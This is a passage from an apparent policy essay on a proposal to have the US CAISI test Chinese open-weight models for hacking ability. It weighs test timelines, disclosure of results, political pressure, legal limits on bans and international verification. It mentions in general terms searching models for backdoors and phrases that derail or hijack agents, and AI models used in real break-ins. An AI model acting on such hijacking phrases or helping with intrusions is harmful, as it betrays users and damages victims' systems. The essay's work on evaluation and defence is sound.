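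| 3–8 | Energy Department laboratories | Train a copy further on writing exploits, look for backdoors and search for phrases that derail the model |
| 4, 8, 12, 16 | State Department and allies | Compare results and agree on joint warnings |
| 5–16 | Information-sharing centre | Looks for the model in reports of real attacks and tells CAISI what the tests missed |
| 9–16 | CAISI | Tests altered versions and, probably, a successor |

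The testers' credibility would be most at risk in the first three days. They would have time to run the tests, since even on UK AISI's hardest range the fastest successful run took little more than five hours. But Japan's AI Safety Institute at first badly underestimated GLM-5.3 because of a fault in its test program, and with a 72-hour deadline it might well have published that result. Such faults usually make a model look weaker than it is, so CAISI could publish a high score almost at once but should hold back a low one until somebody has read the logs.

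Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so CAISI could be testing one model before it had finished with the last. A team assembled for each release would always be late, so the programme needs permanent staff and automated tests.

If the lag stays at four months, a downloadable Chinese model will match a new closed American model about sixteen weeks after its release. CISA could therefore tell utilities in the first week what the American model can do and when criminals will probably have something similar. A small utility may need all sixteen weeks to find and disconnect an old machine, and a warning based on the Chinese model would come only after that model was available.

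### Whether publication helps attackers

A public ranking of models by hacking ability shows defenders which ones are most dangerous, but criminals can also use it to choose which to download. They hardly need it, because Z.ai itself advertised GLM-5.3's exploit-writing score, and the South Korean attacker preferred a DeepSeek model to the one with the best published results.

Publishing detailed test results is more dangerous than publishing model rankings. A list of flaws that a model can exploit, together with the prompts and agent program that worked, would save an attacker days of effort. Remler proposes that the allies agree on the order in which they release test results and warnings. They could tell the makers of the affected software first and the public later, and keep the working prompts to themselves. This would make it harder for other researchers to check the results, but allied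 testers could still check them in private.

### Political pressure

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. The department's secretary can use cautious measurements to advertise, as happened with CAISI's first report on DeepSeek. Officials can also suppress results, and in June CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing.

Fixed rules would make it harder to suppress or distort CAISI's reports. If CAISI had to name its models and tests in advance and publish by a set date, a missing report would be obvious, and comparison with British and Japanese results would expose a distorted one. But Remler's proposal relies on a directive from the commerce secretary, which the next secretary could cancel, so a deadline set in law would last longer.

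Chinese readers have another reason for distrust. In Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), the editors introducing a translation of Remler's report described it as a product of "confrontational" thinking and said the security threats it describes ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. They have some basis for this, since Remler calls his recommendations complementary to actions to "degrade the Chinese AI ecosystem" and wants the twice-yearly reports to inform export controls. An office that wants Chinese developers to fix the problems it finds, or companies elsewhere to believe its findings, would do better to leave sanctions to another body. It could also move the censorship tests to a separate report.

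### Secrets worth keeping

Agencies that test models for weaknesses may want to keep some weaknesses secret for use in their own attacks. The NSA did this with a Windows flaw, but its exploit was stolen and used to spread WannaCry, the malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The American government reviews whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for its own use, but most of these decisions are secret.

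If a model under test discovers a new flaw in real software, the testers should report it to the software's maintainers. Flaws in the model itself are harder to handle, because the phrase that hijacks a company's email agent may also stop an intruder's agent. One possible rule is to disclose every trick that works on products American companies already use, and to let agencies keep the others secret for a limited time. The classified programme at the national laboratories would need such a rule from the start, since outsiders couldn't see what it had found.

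### Chinese models or American ones

One serious objection to monitoring Chinese models is that it leaves CAISI less time to test American ones. American models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face and the spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Remler, by contrast, thinks Western testers have concentrated too much on American developers, who publish documentation and accept outside tests, and have given Chinese developers "a free pass".

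Testing Chinese models conflicts less with testing American ones than it seems to, because the same tests work for both. UK AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range and can now run any model on it. Measuring how far Chinese models lag also requires up-to-date results for American models, as does the early warning in the sixteen-week example. The two do compete for the time of staff who study one model in depth, for example to look for a backdoor. But for routine hacking tests, an office that covered only Chinese models would save little money and miss much of the danger.

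### From monitoring to bans

Critics also fear that a monitoring office will produce the evidence for a ban. This is plausible, since the chairmen's 12 recommendations include both evaluation and prohibitions. But bans don't need test results. When the DeepSeek order came out, the select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, justified it with the committee's own investigation into spying and chip smuggling, not with CAISI's measurements. Good measurements can also count against a ban. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, which weakens the case for banning all Chinese models as insecure.

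American law limits how far a ban could go. The government has wide freedom over its own purchases, and in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that removed the Russian company Kaspersky's software from federal systems. Stopping private citizens from downloading or sharing a model is much harder, because the First Amendment protects a good deal of software and foreign writing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who requested it.

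Whether model weights count as speech is unsettled, since nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, but the Court relied on the app's collection of data from about 170 million Americans. A copy of Qwen on an American server sends nothing to China, so the government would need a different justification, such as the risk of sabotage, and evidence to support it.

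The Commerce Department can also block foreign technology that threatens national security, which Remler lists among the "more aggressive tools". It used this power in 2025 against Chinese software in connected cars. The power rests on an emergency statute that exempts "informational materials", and judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok. A developer of open-weight models would presumably claim the same exemption. A disclosure rule is legally safer, because courts usually let the government require companies to state plain facts about their products.

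Bans would also cost companies money. A small firm that chose a Chinese model because it was free might have no affordable replacement.

### Alternatives to monitoring

Defences work against every model, including foreign models and those nobody has tested, so a government that could afford only defences or monitoring should choose defences. South Korean firms, for example, would still have needed to install their missing security fixes whatever GLM-5.3 had scored in tests. But monitoring would take little money away from defences. KB Kookmin Bank's security budget alone, about $64 million, is at least three times what Remler asks for CAISI's work on all Chinese models. Monitoring can help organisations decide what to repair first, since none repairs everything at once.

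Restricting the use of Chinese models can't replace monitoring of their hacking ability, because it wouldn't hinder an attacker who has already downloaded one.

Better American open-weight models would give companies an alternative to Chinese ones without forbidding anything. The House chairmen asked Trump to give developers of American open-weight models access to federal computers and to have agencies buy their products, according to The Jerusalem Post. This is probably the best answer to dependence on China. But it makes the risk from attackers slightly worse, because an American model that anyone can download is just as hard to recall. A government that pays for such models would have even more reason to test them before release and to return to the NTIA's approach of monitoring open weights from every country.

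An agreement with China might get Chinese developers to report criminal use of their services, or to warn other governments before they publish a model that can write exploits. No American agency can achieve this alone. An agreement may be politically possible, since Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and spoke warmly of China, hours before the chairmen published their warning. But both governments would want to exclude their own hackers' tools, and neither could inspect models the other had not released.

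Promises about published models are easier to verify, since each side can download the weights and repeat the tests. The draft congressional bill on a State Department review includes an initiative to develop "verification approaches for potential international agreements". A testing office would be useful for verification even if relations improved. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for similar access to closed American models.
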